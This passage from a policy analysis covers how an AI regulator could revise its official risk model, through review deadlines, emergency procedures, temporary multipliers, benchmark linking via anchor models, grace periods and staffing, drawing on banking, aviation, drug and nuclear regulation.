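Fixed review dates are good at preventing neglect. OFHEO could have re-estimated its default equations at any time and never did, and the Commission appears never to have used its power to change the 10^25 threshold. With a deadline, officials don't have to persuade anyone that a review is needed, so a company that would lose from a revision can't stop it just by arguing that the time isn't right. If the regulator misses the date, the failure is obvious and a court may be able to enforce the duty. Fixed dates also let staff, experts and developers plan, as banks can with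 the Fed's yearly cycle.

Under a fixed schedule, officials can meet a deadline with a superficial review, and a breakthrough may come a week after the new version takes effect. Developers also know the dates, so one with a system just under the limit has a reason to release it before the next revision, especially if it plans to publish the weights.

Event-based revisions respond to evidence, but someone has to declare that a triggering event has occurred. Officials who do so admit that the current estimates may be wrong, and perhaps that the regulator has approved dangerous systems, so they are tempted to wait for one more study. Developers will argue over words such as "significantly" in the trigger's definition, and where the evidence comes from their own usage logs, they may effectively decide whether the regulator learns of the event.

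Numerical thresholds reduce these disputes, although developers might find ways to stay just below them. The regulator could also let somebody else declare that a trigger has been met, such as a panel of independent scientists like the one that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. A trigger should lead only to a review. If the regulator must publish a decision within 30 days but can decide that nothing needs to change, a false alarm takes up some staff time and developers have less reason to fight over the definition.

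### A deadline, triggers and an expiry date

The obvious compromise is to set a maximum interval between reviews and let certain events trigger one sooner. The Code already requires this of developers, who must reassess their safety frameworks after 12 months or when they have reason to doubt them, whichever comes first.

Suppose an official risk model has a six-month review interval and a one-month lag. One month after a new version takes effect, a better scaffold triples attackers' chance of success without changing test scores. If nothing else changed, a regulator that revised only on schedule would publish estimates that were too low by a factor of three for the next five months. If the new scaffold triggered a revision, the regulator could correct the estimates after one month. The six-month deadline would still force a review if nothing unusual happened.

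The maximum time between reviews should differ between parts of the model. Score mappings need a review every few months at the recent pace of change, while a yearly review of the structure may be enough if new pathways can trigger an earlier one. A partial revision shouldn't reset the deadline for a full review, because a regulator could then put off the full review indefinitely by repeatedly correcting one parameter.

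A sunset clause is stronger than a review date because the rule expires unless somebody renews it. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act has only a weak sunset clause, since the power renews by default. A strong clause puts more pressure on officials, but the protection may disappear before they act. In July 2023 the US Congress let a programme for securing dangerous chemical plants expire. Under the programme, the government sorted plants into tiers by calculated risk and could make the riskiest ones improve their security. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked quick passage, and inspectors lost their authority.

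If an AI risk model expired in the same way, developers would gain from every delay in revising it. It would be safer to keep the limit in force and let only the model's numbers expire, with a cautious default to replace them. For example, the regulator could keep using an expired version but raise its estimates by 19% a month, which matches a four-month doubling time at e = 1. A system with a $20 million estimate would exceed the $25 million limit in the second month. Developers would then want the revision to be on time. They could fairly object to facing higher estimates because the regulator was late, and a regulator that preferred the higher estimates might delay on purpose, so the law would also need a date after which developers could take the regulator to court.

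### What emergency procedures allow

A serious error may need correcting before any ordinary procedure can finish. Other fields have several ways of acting first and consulting later.

| Route | When it takes effect | When it ends | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interim final rule | Usually on publication | No automatic end | Public comment; courts |
| US temporary drug scheduling | At least 30 days after notice | 2 years, plus up to 1 more | Ordinary procedure for a permanent ban |
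| US emergency airworthiness directive | When the aircraft's operator receives it | No automatic end | Public comment; courts |
| EU urgent delegated act | At once | When Parliament or the Council objects | Parliament and Council |
| EU urgent implementing act | At once | Normally within 6 months | Committee of national officials within 14 days |

US agencies can skip notice and comment if they find good cause, meaning that the usual procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency publishes this finding and its reasons with the rule. An agency that issues an interim final rule also asks for comments and is then supposed to confirm, change or withdraw the rule.

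Courts read the exception narrowly. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule that let a truck engine maker pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke an emissions limit. The emergency was mainly the company's own difficulties. Courts have also rejected claims of urgency that an agency created through its own delay. But an agency can take some time to prepare an emergency rule. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted one on vaccinating health workers, although officials had spent two months writing it.

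An AI regulator would therefore have a stronger case for claiming an emergency if it kept a log of its model's assumptions and reviewed the log on schedule. The regulator could then show a judge when the evidence changed and how quickly it reacted. A regulator that had ignored its model for two years would find it much harder to claim an emergency.

Temporary drug scheduling lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ban a drug for a limited time on less evidence than a permanent ban requires. This suits new drugs, because chemists can alter a banned molecule faster than officials can study the new one. Officials must consider eight factors before a permanent ban, including the drug's chemistry and how addictive it is, but only three before a temporary one: the pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. The DEA notifies the health department, publishes its intention,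 waits at least 30 days and issues the order. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, although a person prosecuted under it can dispute its validity.

Emergency airworthiness directives are the fastest of these routes. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous fault that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it sends a directive straight to the operators, who must follow it as soon as they receive it. The FAA publishes the directive and takes comments afterwards.

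The AI Act has no equivalent urgency procedure. The EU has one for delegated acts and one for implementing acts, but each is available only where a law provides for it, as the EU's animal health law does for delegated acts. The European Commission's delegated acts under the AI Act must still go through the usual objection period, even after the July 2026 amendment, and the Act's general procedure for implementing acts has no urgent version.

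### Restricting a product doesn't correct the model

The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a single general-purpose model. That power is different from the power to correct a risk calculation, as events in the US in June 2026 illustrate.

On 12 June the US government used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

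Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concerns (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Two days later, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

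The government doesn't appear to have published an estimate of harm at either point, so outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer in those 18 days or officials changed their minds about the danger. Other developers also learned little about what would get their own models blocked.

Suppose the toy model's score mapping gives a 4% chance of success for a score of 40%, but the true figure is 6%. Withdrawing one system with that score removes the $30 million of harm it would have caused. Every other system that scores 40% still has an official estimate of $20 million, which falls within the limit. Correcting the mapping would fix all these estimates at once, but it wouldn't take any system off the market until the regulator enforced the limit.

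The FAA made the opposite choice with the Boeing 737 MAX. Nine days after one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the suspected fault. In an updated risk calculation that December, it estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

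A regulator needs the power to put a hold on a system and the power to revise its own risk model, and it can use the hold to gain time for the revision. Eighteen days is enough to rerun many tests, although probably not to consult a new panel of experts. A law could allow a short hold, with written reasons, if the regulator starts reviewing its risk model the same day. A hold can't help once a developer has published the weights, which is a reason to impose it before release.

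### Temporary multipliers

A regulator can also make a rough, temporary correction to its estimates while it prepares a full revision. Suppose early tests suggest that a new scaffold raises attackers' chance of success by between a quarter and a half. The regulator could multiply every estimate by 1.5 for 90 days. A system estimated at $20 million would rise to $30 million and exceed the limit, while one at $10 million would rise to $15 million and still pass. The regulator wouldn't have to change the equations or the score mapping, and developers could calculate the effect immediately.

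The multiplier is a crude correction because it also penalises systems that gain nothing from the scaffold. A fixed surcharge would represent a new pathway better. If the pathway adds $40 million of harm whichever system criminals use, a $40 million surcharge would fit every system, but the multiplier would have to be 3 for a system at $20 million and 5 for one at $10 million. If the model already has a safety margin for future growth, the regulator should check that the multiplier doesn't count the same growth twice.

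Bank regulators have a similar tool, called the countercyclical capital buffer, which they can raise in good times and cut in a crisis. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut Britain's rate from 1% to zero with immediate effect, and it restored the rate to 1% in December 2022. The Bank already had the authority to make these changes, and an AI law could likewise authorize a regulator in advance to apply a multiplier of up to 3, say, for up to 180 days after a defined trigger. The regulator would then be applying an existing rule, so it would be less likely to need the good-cause exception in the US or a new delegated act in the EU. Increases in the bank buffer normally take effect after a year so that banks can prepare, but an AI regulator would need increases to apply at once.

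The greater danger is that nobody removes the multiplier. It makes the estimates look cautious, so the pressure to finish the real revision fades, and no official wants to be responsible for lowering the numbers just before an attack. In 2004 the Basel II banking standards included a provisional multiplier of 1.06 to keep total capital from falling when banks began using their own risk models. EU banks were still applying it at the end of 2024. The DEA's temporary ban on chemical relatives of fentanyl began in February 2018 and was supposed to last two years. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Large majorities supported that decision, so how long the ban has lasted doesn't show that it was a mistake.

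Interim rules can last for similar reasons. In a sample the GAO examined in 2012, agencies had asked for comments on 77 major rules issued without a proposal. The agencies never published a follow-up rule or otherwise answered the comments for 26 of those rules.

Under US workplace safety law, an emergency standard takes effect immediately and also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which the agency is supposed to finish within six months. An AI regulator could adopt a similar safeguard by opening the full revision on the day it introduces a stopgap multiplier. It could also publish every estimate with and without the multiplier, so that readers can see how much difference it makes.

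If the multiplier of 1.5 expires before the revision is ready, the $30 million estimate drops back to $20 million and the system passes, even though everyone involved knows the lower number is wrong. The regulator should therefore be able to renew the multiplier once if it publishes new evidence and a date for the revision, just as the DEA can renew a temporary ban once. Any further renewal should need approval from whoever sets the limit on harm, because by then the multiplier has become part of the policy.

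## How can a regulator change the model without making old and new results incomparable?

Every revision makes new estimates harder to compare with old ones. Suppose the leading AI system's estimated harm was $40 million a year under the old version of the toy model, and its successor's is $76 million a year under the new version. Between the two estimates, the regulator adopted a harder test, switched to a better scaffold and asked a new panel of experts for the score mapping. AI may have become almost twice as dangerous, or the increase may come only from the changes in method. Lawmakers can't sensibly tighten or relax the limit until they know which.

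People can confuse the effect of revising a model with the effect of measuring a different period. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* called faster AI progress the most relevant news from the update and contrasted it with METR's old estimate that time horizons double every seven months. But that estimate covered the whole period since 2019. For the period since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The revision therefore accounts for only about 20 days of the gap between seven months and 89 days, and the switch to a more recent period accounts for the rest.

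### Linking two tests through an older AI model

The regulator can run an older AI model, called an anchor, on the new test, with the same scaffold and token budget as on the old one. The anchor's ability hasn't changed, so apart from random variation, any difference between its two scores comes from the tests.

Education researchers developed the mathematics to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

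chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Taking the logarithm of the odds makes this easier to use:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = ability − difficulty

The result is in units called logits. A 50% chance of success is 0 logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose the anchor scores 60% on the old test (0.405 logits) and 30% on the new one (−0.847 logits). The new test is then 1.25 logits harder. A new AI system that scores 50% on the new test (0 logits) would therefore score 1.25 logits on the old one, or about 78%. In the toy model, 78% corresponds to about $56 million of harm a year. A regulator that looked up 50% in the old table would get $30 million.

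The link fails if the anchor gets a better scaffold for its second run. Suppose the scaffold raises the anchor's score on the new test from 30% to 45%. The regulator would then underestimate the new test's difficulty, placing it only 0.61 logits above the old test's. The newcomer's 50% would convert to 65% on the old test, and its estimated harm would be $44 million. The regulator can avoid this error by running the anchor on the new test with both scaffolds, which measures the scaffold's effect separately. If the scaffold helps equally on the old test, the anchor would now score 74% there, and its own estimated harm should rise from $40 million to $52 million, even though it hasn't been retrained.

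A single anchor also doesn't show how uncertain the link is. With 100 independent tasks in each test, the 1.25-logit estimate has a 95% range of about 0.67 to 1.84 from chance alone. The newcomer's score on the old test could then be anywhere from 66% to 86%, even if its 50% on the new test were exact.

Suppose a second anchor falls from 80% to 65%. Based on its results, the new test is only 0.77 logits harder, and the newcomer would score 68% on the old test. The anchors might disagree by chance, or because the new test has more of the tasks that the second anchor is good at. Scores on the two tests might also rise at different rates as ability improves.

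Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the combined score mentioned earlier, allows for different rates by multiplying ability minus difficulty by a slope for each test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. An AI model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on the shallower test, WeirdML, but only about 13 on the steeper one, ARC-AGI. The regulator needs two anchors to determine both a difficulty and a slope, and in this example they put the newcomer at 73%. But two anchors will always fit the equation perfectly, so the regulator needs a third to find out whether the equation is wrong.

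Anchors work best when they score near the middle of both tests. For an anchor at 5%, solving one more task out of 100 changes the result by 0.19 logits, compared with 0.04 for an anchor at 50%. Anchors will score low on very hard new tests, which regulators will want because they last longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspect that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, their paper behind Epoch's index, overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because so few models do well on them. A regulator should expect to correct the link between an old test and a very hard new one once stronger systems arrive.

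### Keeping some tasks in common

Developers retire old AI models, so an anchor may not be available. The regulator can instead keep some old tasks in the new test, which requires only the records of how the retired system did on them. Suppose the retired system scored 60% on the whole old test and 50% on the 40 tasks that the regulator kept, and the new system scores 70% on those 40. The new system is then 0.847 logits more able. Adding this to the retired system's 0.405 logits (60%) on the old test gives the new system 1.25 logits, which is again 78%. The two methods will rarely agree this closely on real data, and a large gap between them would be a reason to distrust both.

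Common tasks are more exposed to contamination because they stay in use for longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) checked for contamination by removing all the public tasks. Most models' time horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the model is just very good at a few of them. Either way, a link between old and new results can depend heavily on a handful of tasks, so the regulator should keep the common tasks secret and choose them from every part of the test.

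Error also accumulates when the regulator chains links together. If each link has a standard error of 0.3 logits, as in the 100-task example, four successive changes of test produce a standard error of 0.6. Four such changes could happen within a year or two. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks released in January as already nearly saturated. Keeping one anchor or one block of tasks through several versions lets the regulator compare the first version with the last directly.

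### Epoch AI's index

Epoch's index links dozens of tests, and no AI model has to take them all. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because so few scores give little evidence of how one test relates to another. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 tests and 264 models.

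Because the equation uses only differences between ability and difficulty, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These two models therefore have no margin of error on the scale, however noisy their test results were, and every other model's margin shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. A regulator that set its scale the same way would have to explain this, or developers might think it had measured those two systems perfectly.

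Epoch has already had to correct a test that the index uses. In June 2026, after an audit, it released a second version of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose, that the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, and that Epoch ran some older models on the new version. For models with only an old score, Epoch rescales the result to allow for the faulty problems. Because 43% of the problems in the main part were faulty, it counts 57% as full marks, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

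Epoch's method has two weaknesses that matter more for regulation than for tracking general progress. First, many of its scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds, which is the error in the anchor example on a larger scale. Second, its equation gives each AI model a single level of ability. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. If a regulator added coding tasks and used only Claude models as anchors, the new test would seem easier than it is for other developers' AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four kinds of ability instead of one, which is more realistic, but each additional ability needs its own anchors. A regulator concerned with hacking could more simply link hacking tests only to each other.

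A regulator also cannot assume that a developer's version of an index uses the same scale as the public one. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use and added hundreds of tests, most of them private. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that too few results connect the private tests to the public ones for the two sets of scores to be comparable.

### METR's re-estimates

METR's January 2026 revision used both anchors and common tasks. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, modified 53 and added 73 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). That left 102 tasks unchanged, or 45% of the new set. METR also re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffolds, or were too weak when released to affect the trend.

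The results show why a single anchor would have been misleading:

| AI model | Time horizon, old tasks (minutes) | Time horizon, new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If METR had compared old and new results for GPT-4 alone, it would have concluded that the new tasks cut a model's measured time horizon by more than half, while GPT-5 alone would have suggested that they lengthen it by half. No single correction can therefore convert the old results into new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty, and accepts that it is now measuring something slightly different, but its estimates for strong models are more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5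 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

METR didn't re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it joined their old estimates to the new series. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which is reassuring about the long trend. But the old and new series share those early estimates, so some agreement was inevitable.

### Running both versions and explaining the difference

METR also changed the software that runs its tests, and ran the old and new versions in parallel to measure the effect. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 under the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of the five AI models compared, two scored significantly higher under the old software. Three models tested on the new tasks scored almost the same with both. METR concluded that the software change explained a relatively small share of the revision.

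A regulator can also apply the old and new versions of a whole risk model to the same systems for a while, with only the old one binding. Developers see how their estimates will change, and outsiders can look for mistakes. But if AI capability doubles every four months and e = 1, a three-month parallel run leaves the binding estimates too low by a further factor of 1.7. Applying the new version to last year's systems gives much of the same information without the delay, if the regulator can still run them.

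The regulator should then publish how much of the difference comes from each change, by making the changes one at a time. The rise from $40 million to $76 million might break down like this:

| Step | Old-test score or equivalent | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system, old version | 60% | $40 million |
| Replace it with the newcomer | 78% | $56 million |
| Add the better scaffold | 84% | $61 million |
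| Use the new experts' mapping, which raises every chance of success by a quarter | 84% | $76 million |

The harder test adds nothing to the estimate, because the regulator has converted the scores. The first two changes, worth $21 million, reflect stronger AI. The last $15 million comes from the new experts judging the same ability differently. They may have learned something about criminals, or they may be more pessimistic than the previous panel. The regulator could find out by asking a few members of the old panel to repeat their estimates, so that they act as anchors too.

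The dollar amount attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. Applying the new mapping first would have raised last year's estimate from $40 million to $50 million, so the mapping would seem to account for $10 million of the rise instead of $15 million. In either order, it multiplies the estimate by 1.25. The regulator should therefore publish multipliers, or at least fix the order before it knows the results. Otherwise it could choose the order that made the rise look more like progress in AI or more like a technical correction.

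### Who has to meet the new version, and when?

A developer may need time to respond even when it understands why its estimate rose. The law can delay the new version's effective date or give existing systems a grace period after that date.

Some regulators let firms adopt a new rule before it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) describes a US limit on large banks' borrowing that took effect in April 2026 but that banks could adopt from January. That rule relaxed requirements, so early adoption did little to undermine its purpose. But a new AI risk model would raise some estimates and lower others, so developers who could choose a version for each system would pick whichever gave the lower estimate. The regulator should require a developer that switches early to do so for all its systems.

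Regulators need to limit repeated use of grace periods. Under a 2026 rule on small US banks' capital, banks that fall below the standard have four quarters to recover, up from two, but RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) notes that they can't use more than eight grace quarters in five years. If an AI risk model were revised every quarter, with a year's grace after each revision, a developer could always be four versions behind. A shorter grace period that starts when a system first fails, and doesn't restart with each revision, would prevent this.

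Systems already on the market are the hardest to treat fairly. The EU's AI Act gave general-purpose models released before August 2025 two years to comply. Its duties for high-risk systems mostly don't apply to existing ones until the developer significantly changes the design. Such exemptions protect developers that followed the rules at the time, but a system can become more dangerous without any change to its design, as the 74% score in the anchor example shows.

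A regulator can reasonably apply the new version of the risk model to closed AI models after a grace period of a few months, because their developers still control them. Developers can't control open-weight models after release, so the regulator can only include those in its estimate of what criminals can already do.

An exemption for released systems also strengthens developers' incentive to release just before a revision takes effect. Suppose the regulator publishes a stricter version in March that takes effect in June. A system estimated at $24 million under the old version and $40 million under the new one would fail the $25 million limit in June, but its developer could release it in May and be exempt. Governments face the same problem with tax increases, so they sometimes apply them from the day they announce them.

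An AI regulator could exempt only systems released before it published the new version. Where the law requires notice and comment, the cut-off would have to be the date of the proposal, because that is when developers learn of the planned change. This is harsh on a developer that planned a release in good faith, and the regulator may drop the change after reading the comments. A fair compromise would let developers release closed systems during the notice period without a lasting exemption, but require open-weight releases to meet both versions.

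### Averaging old and new results

The Federal Reserve's April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, would average stress test results over two years, which spreads a change over time instead of postponing all of it. In its example, a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in one test and 5.5 in the next, so the bank's buffer would be based on the average, 4.5. Because averaging also phases in changes to the Fed's models, the Fed proposed to drop its separate policy of phasing in the largest ones over two years.

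The Fed originally wanted to start averaging with the 2024 and 2025 results, but postponed this until 2028 because of the public comment on its models. AI developers could similarly demand that a regulator average only results from versions of its risk model that they had a chance to comment on.

The Fed used test results from 2019 to 2024 to estimate that averaging would reduce the yearly volatility of banks' buffers by about 17%, and by 44% for the largest banks. The earlier calculation, which assumed that results are independent from year to year, gave 50%. The Fed expects the whole reform to halve volatility, and averaging may account for less of that reduction than the earlier calculation implied, except at the largest banks.

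Averaging results across years reduces noise but delays the response to trends, as the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues. Projected falls in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026, so averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter. Once the projected falls start to grow, averaging will hold requirements down while risk is rising.

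AI risk has so far behaved more like a trend. If the true value grows by a factor of g between two versions, the average of the two results is too low by a factor of 2g/(g + 1). With a four-month doubling time and e = 1, g is 8 for annual versions, so the average is too low by a factor of 1.8. For quarterly versions, the factor is 1.25. The error cannot exceed a factor of two, because the newest result counts for half of the average. Averaging is therefore less dangerous than a long delay, but its error comes on top of those from the revision lag and the review interval.

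The regulator could also apply increases in an estimate at once and average only decreases. The Fed considered averaging increases but not decreases, and rejected it because it would have smoothed requirements less and left them lower on average. An AI regulator that averaged only decreases would also get less smoothing, and its estimates would be somewhat too high, since upward errors would count in full. For harm that can't be undone, overestimating the risk is probably better than underestimating it, as long as the regulator also publishes the unaveraged figure.

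### How much predictability is worth the delay?

The technical remedies take little extra time, because a regulator can re-run its anchors while it tests the newcomers. The legal ones cost more:

| Device | What developers gain | Cost at a four-month doubling time and e = 1 | Incentive to release early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice | Time to prepare | Estimates another 1.7 times too low | Strong if released systems are exempt |
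| Three-month parallel run | A preview of their new estimates | Another 1.7 times too low | Strong, since developers can see exactly who will fail |
| Grace period for released closed systems | Time to add safeguards | No delay for new systems | Weak if the period is short |
| Averaging two annual results | Smaller jumps | 1.8 times too low | Moderate, since half of any increase comes later |

If the regulator gave notice of a change and only then ran the old and new models in parallel, the process would take six months and leave estimates 2.8 times too low. Running both models during the notice period gives developers the same information in three months.

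Predictability also has some safety value. A developer that can foresee its risk estimate can build safeguards before it finishes a system, while one that expects arbitrary jumps may stop planning and spend its money on lawyers. Committing to a published method and a regular timetable is better for the regulator than promising not to change its estimates, because developers can plan around the method and timetable even when the estimates change at short notice.

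## What staff, money and access does frequent revision require?

Every step of a revision requires staff, including re-running old AI models and explaining each change to developers. No one has published the cost of an official AI risk model, but a rough estimate is still useful because it shows which parts of the work grow when a regulator revises more often.

### A staffing estimate

Suppose a regulator models three risks: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Each year, 12 new AI systems warrant full testing. Each employee works 44 weeks a year, and the estimate excludes managers and office staff. The workloads are guesses, informed by the earlier findings that a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that SaferAI's expert elicitation took weeks or months for one scenario.

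| Task | Assumed work | Staff for one revision a year | Staff for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor releases, incidents and research | 4 people all year | 4 | 4 |
| Obtain access | 2 person-weeks per AI system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Build and repair tests | 8 people per risk, all year | 24 | 24 |
| Test new systems | 20 person-weeks per system and risk | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Retest older systems as anchors | 24 person-weeks per risk and revision | 1.6 | 6.5 |
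| Re-estimate parameters | 80 person-weeks per risk and revision | 5.5 | 21.8 |
| Work with outside reviewers | 20 person-weeks per risk and revision | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Publish the new version | 12 person-weeks per risk and revision | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Answer objections | 40 person-weeks per risk and revision | 2.7 | 10.9 |
| Defend the model in court | 3 lawyers all year | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 60 | 96 |

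A regulator needs about 48 people however often it revises its models, plus 12 for each revision per year. Yearly revision therefore takes about 60 people, quarterly revision about 96 (60% more than yearly), and monthly revision about 192.

Staffing also depends on how many AI systems need testing. If the number rose from 12 to 24 a year, the regulator would need another 17 people, almost half the extra staff required to move from yearly to quarterly revision.

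The least certain rows are the re-estimation of parameters and the answers to objections, which together make up a third of the quarterly total. Both could be smaller. If two of the four revisions reused the existing score mapping and each needed only a quarter of the work of a full revision, re-estimation would take 13.6 people instead of 21.8. But answering objections could also take more staff, because developers might object more or sue more often when the numbers change four times a year. Barr had a similar worry about the Fed's staff, who have to answer comments and run the stress test in the same year.

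The averages also don't show how timing affects staffing. To keep the revision lag near one month, the regulator has to complete 80 person-weeks of re-estimation for each risk in about four weeks, which takes 20 people. If it revised all three risks at once, it would need 60 people for one month and have little for them to do in the next two. It could instead revise hacking in January, biology in February and loss of control in March, then start again. That schedule would keep the same 20 people busy all year and still produce a new version for each risk every quarter.

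### Wages cost more than computing

At an assumed $250,000 per employee, including pensions and offices, the staff would cost $15 million a year for yearly revision and $24 million for quarterly revision, so each additional revision of all three risks costs $3 million. With that cost and the same invented loss of $0.5 million a month for each month of the model's age, the earlier square-root rule gives a best interval of about 3.5 months.

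Computing costs much less than wages, at least for hacking tests. In AISI's joint study with Irregular, the average attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $20,000. At that rate, testing 12 systems for three risks would cost $720,000 a year, and re-running three anchors at each quarterly revision would add $720,000. The total is about 6% of the quarterly wage bill.

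Other tests are more expensive. An uplift study requires paid participants, and one that involves laboratory biology also requires a secure laboratory. If the regulator wants to fine-tune open-weight models, as a capable attacker might, it needs its own chips or a contract to rent them.

### The nuclear regulator's models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has maintained official risk models for decades and has one for every operating nuclear plant in the country. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds and updates these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. In the early 2010s, just under 80 of them covered 104 reactors, because similar reactors on one site can share a model.

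A SPAR model starts from an event such as a loss of outside power and works through the safety systems that must then work. It combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. When inspectors find a fault, analysts rerun the model with the fault included. If the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, the NRC rates it green and leaves the plant's owner to correct it. If the increase was more than one in 10,000, the NRC rates the fault red, which leads to the closest supervision.

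Plant owners have their own risk models, often more detailed than the NRC's. The NRC compares its results with theirs, so it can question an owner's figure without relying on the owner's calculation. An AI regulator could likewise ask developers for their estimates and investigate the largest differences from its own.

The NRC's timetable would not suit AI. Its analysts update a plant's model when the plant changes or better information arrives, but the laboratory re-estimates the industry's average failure rates only about every five years. Recent updates used data up to 2010, 2015 and 2020. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 15 times between updates. Pumps don't improve that quickly, and operating records from a hundred reactors provide far more evidence about them than anyone has about catastrophic AI misuse.

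The way the NRC organises the work is easier to copy. The laboratory keeps specialists from one decade to the next, and all the models use the same software and many of the same failure rates. Analysts revising one plant's model can therefore concentrate on what is unique to that plant. The NRC's total budget is roughly $900 million a year, and it doesn't appear to list the cost of the models separately. By law, the NRC recovers nearly all of this through fees on the companies it regulates.

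### What the three AI bodies have

In Europe the job would probably fall to the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety team differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, while *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Parliament the team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

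By any of these counts, the whole safety team is smaller than the estimated 60 people needed for yearly revision, and it already has to supervise developers under the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

The EU's AI Office may get more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described an expansion of 38 people as already under way, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a plan for 40 new contract positions in two of the office's units. Most of these may be the same jobs McNeil described.

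Outsiders have asked for many more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Neither had an official risk model in mind, but adding the 96 people for quarterly revision to the 72 now in those two units gives 168, so a regulator of the size they want could probably maintain such a model.

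Britain's AISI would find the technical work easiest. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and Transformer reports that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in a single year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has advertised jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. AI companies pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has still brought top technical talent into government. However, it lacks the authority to compel a company to share a model, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

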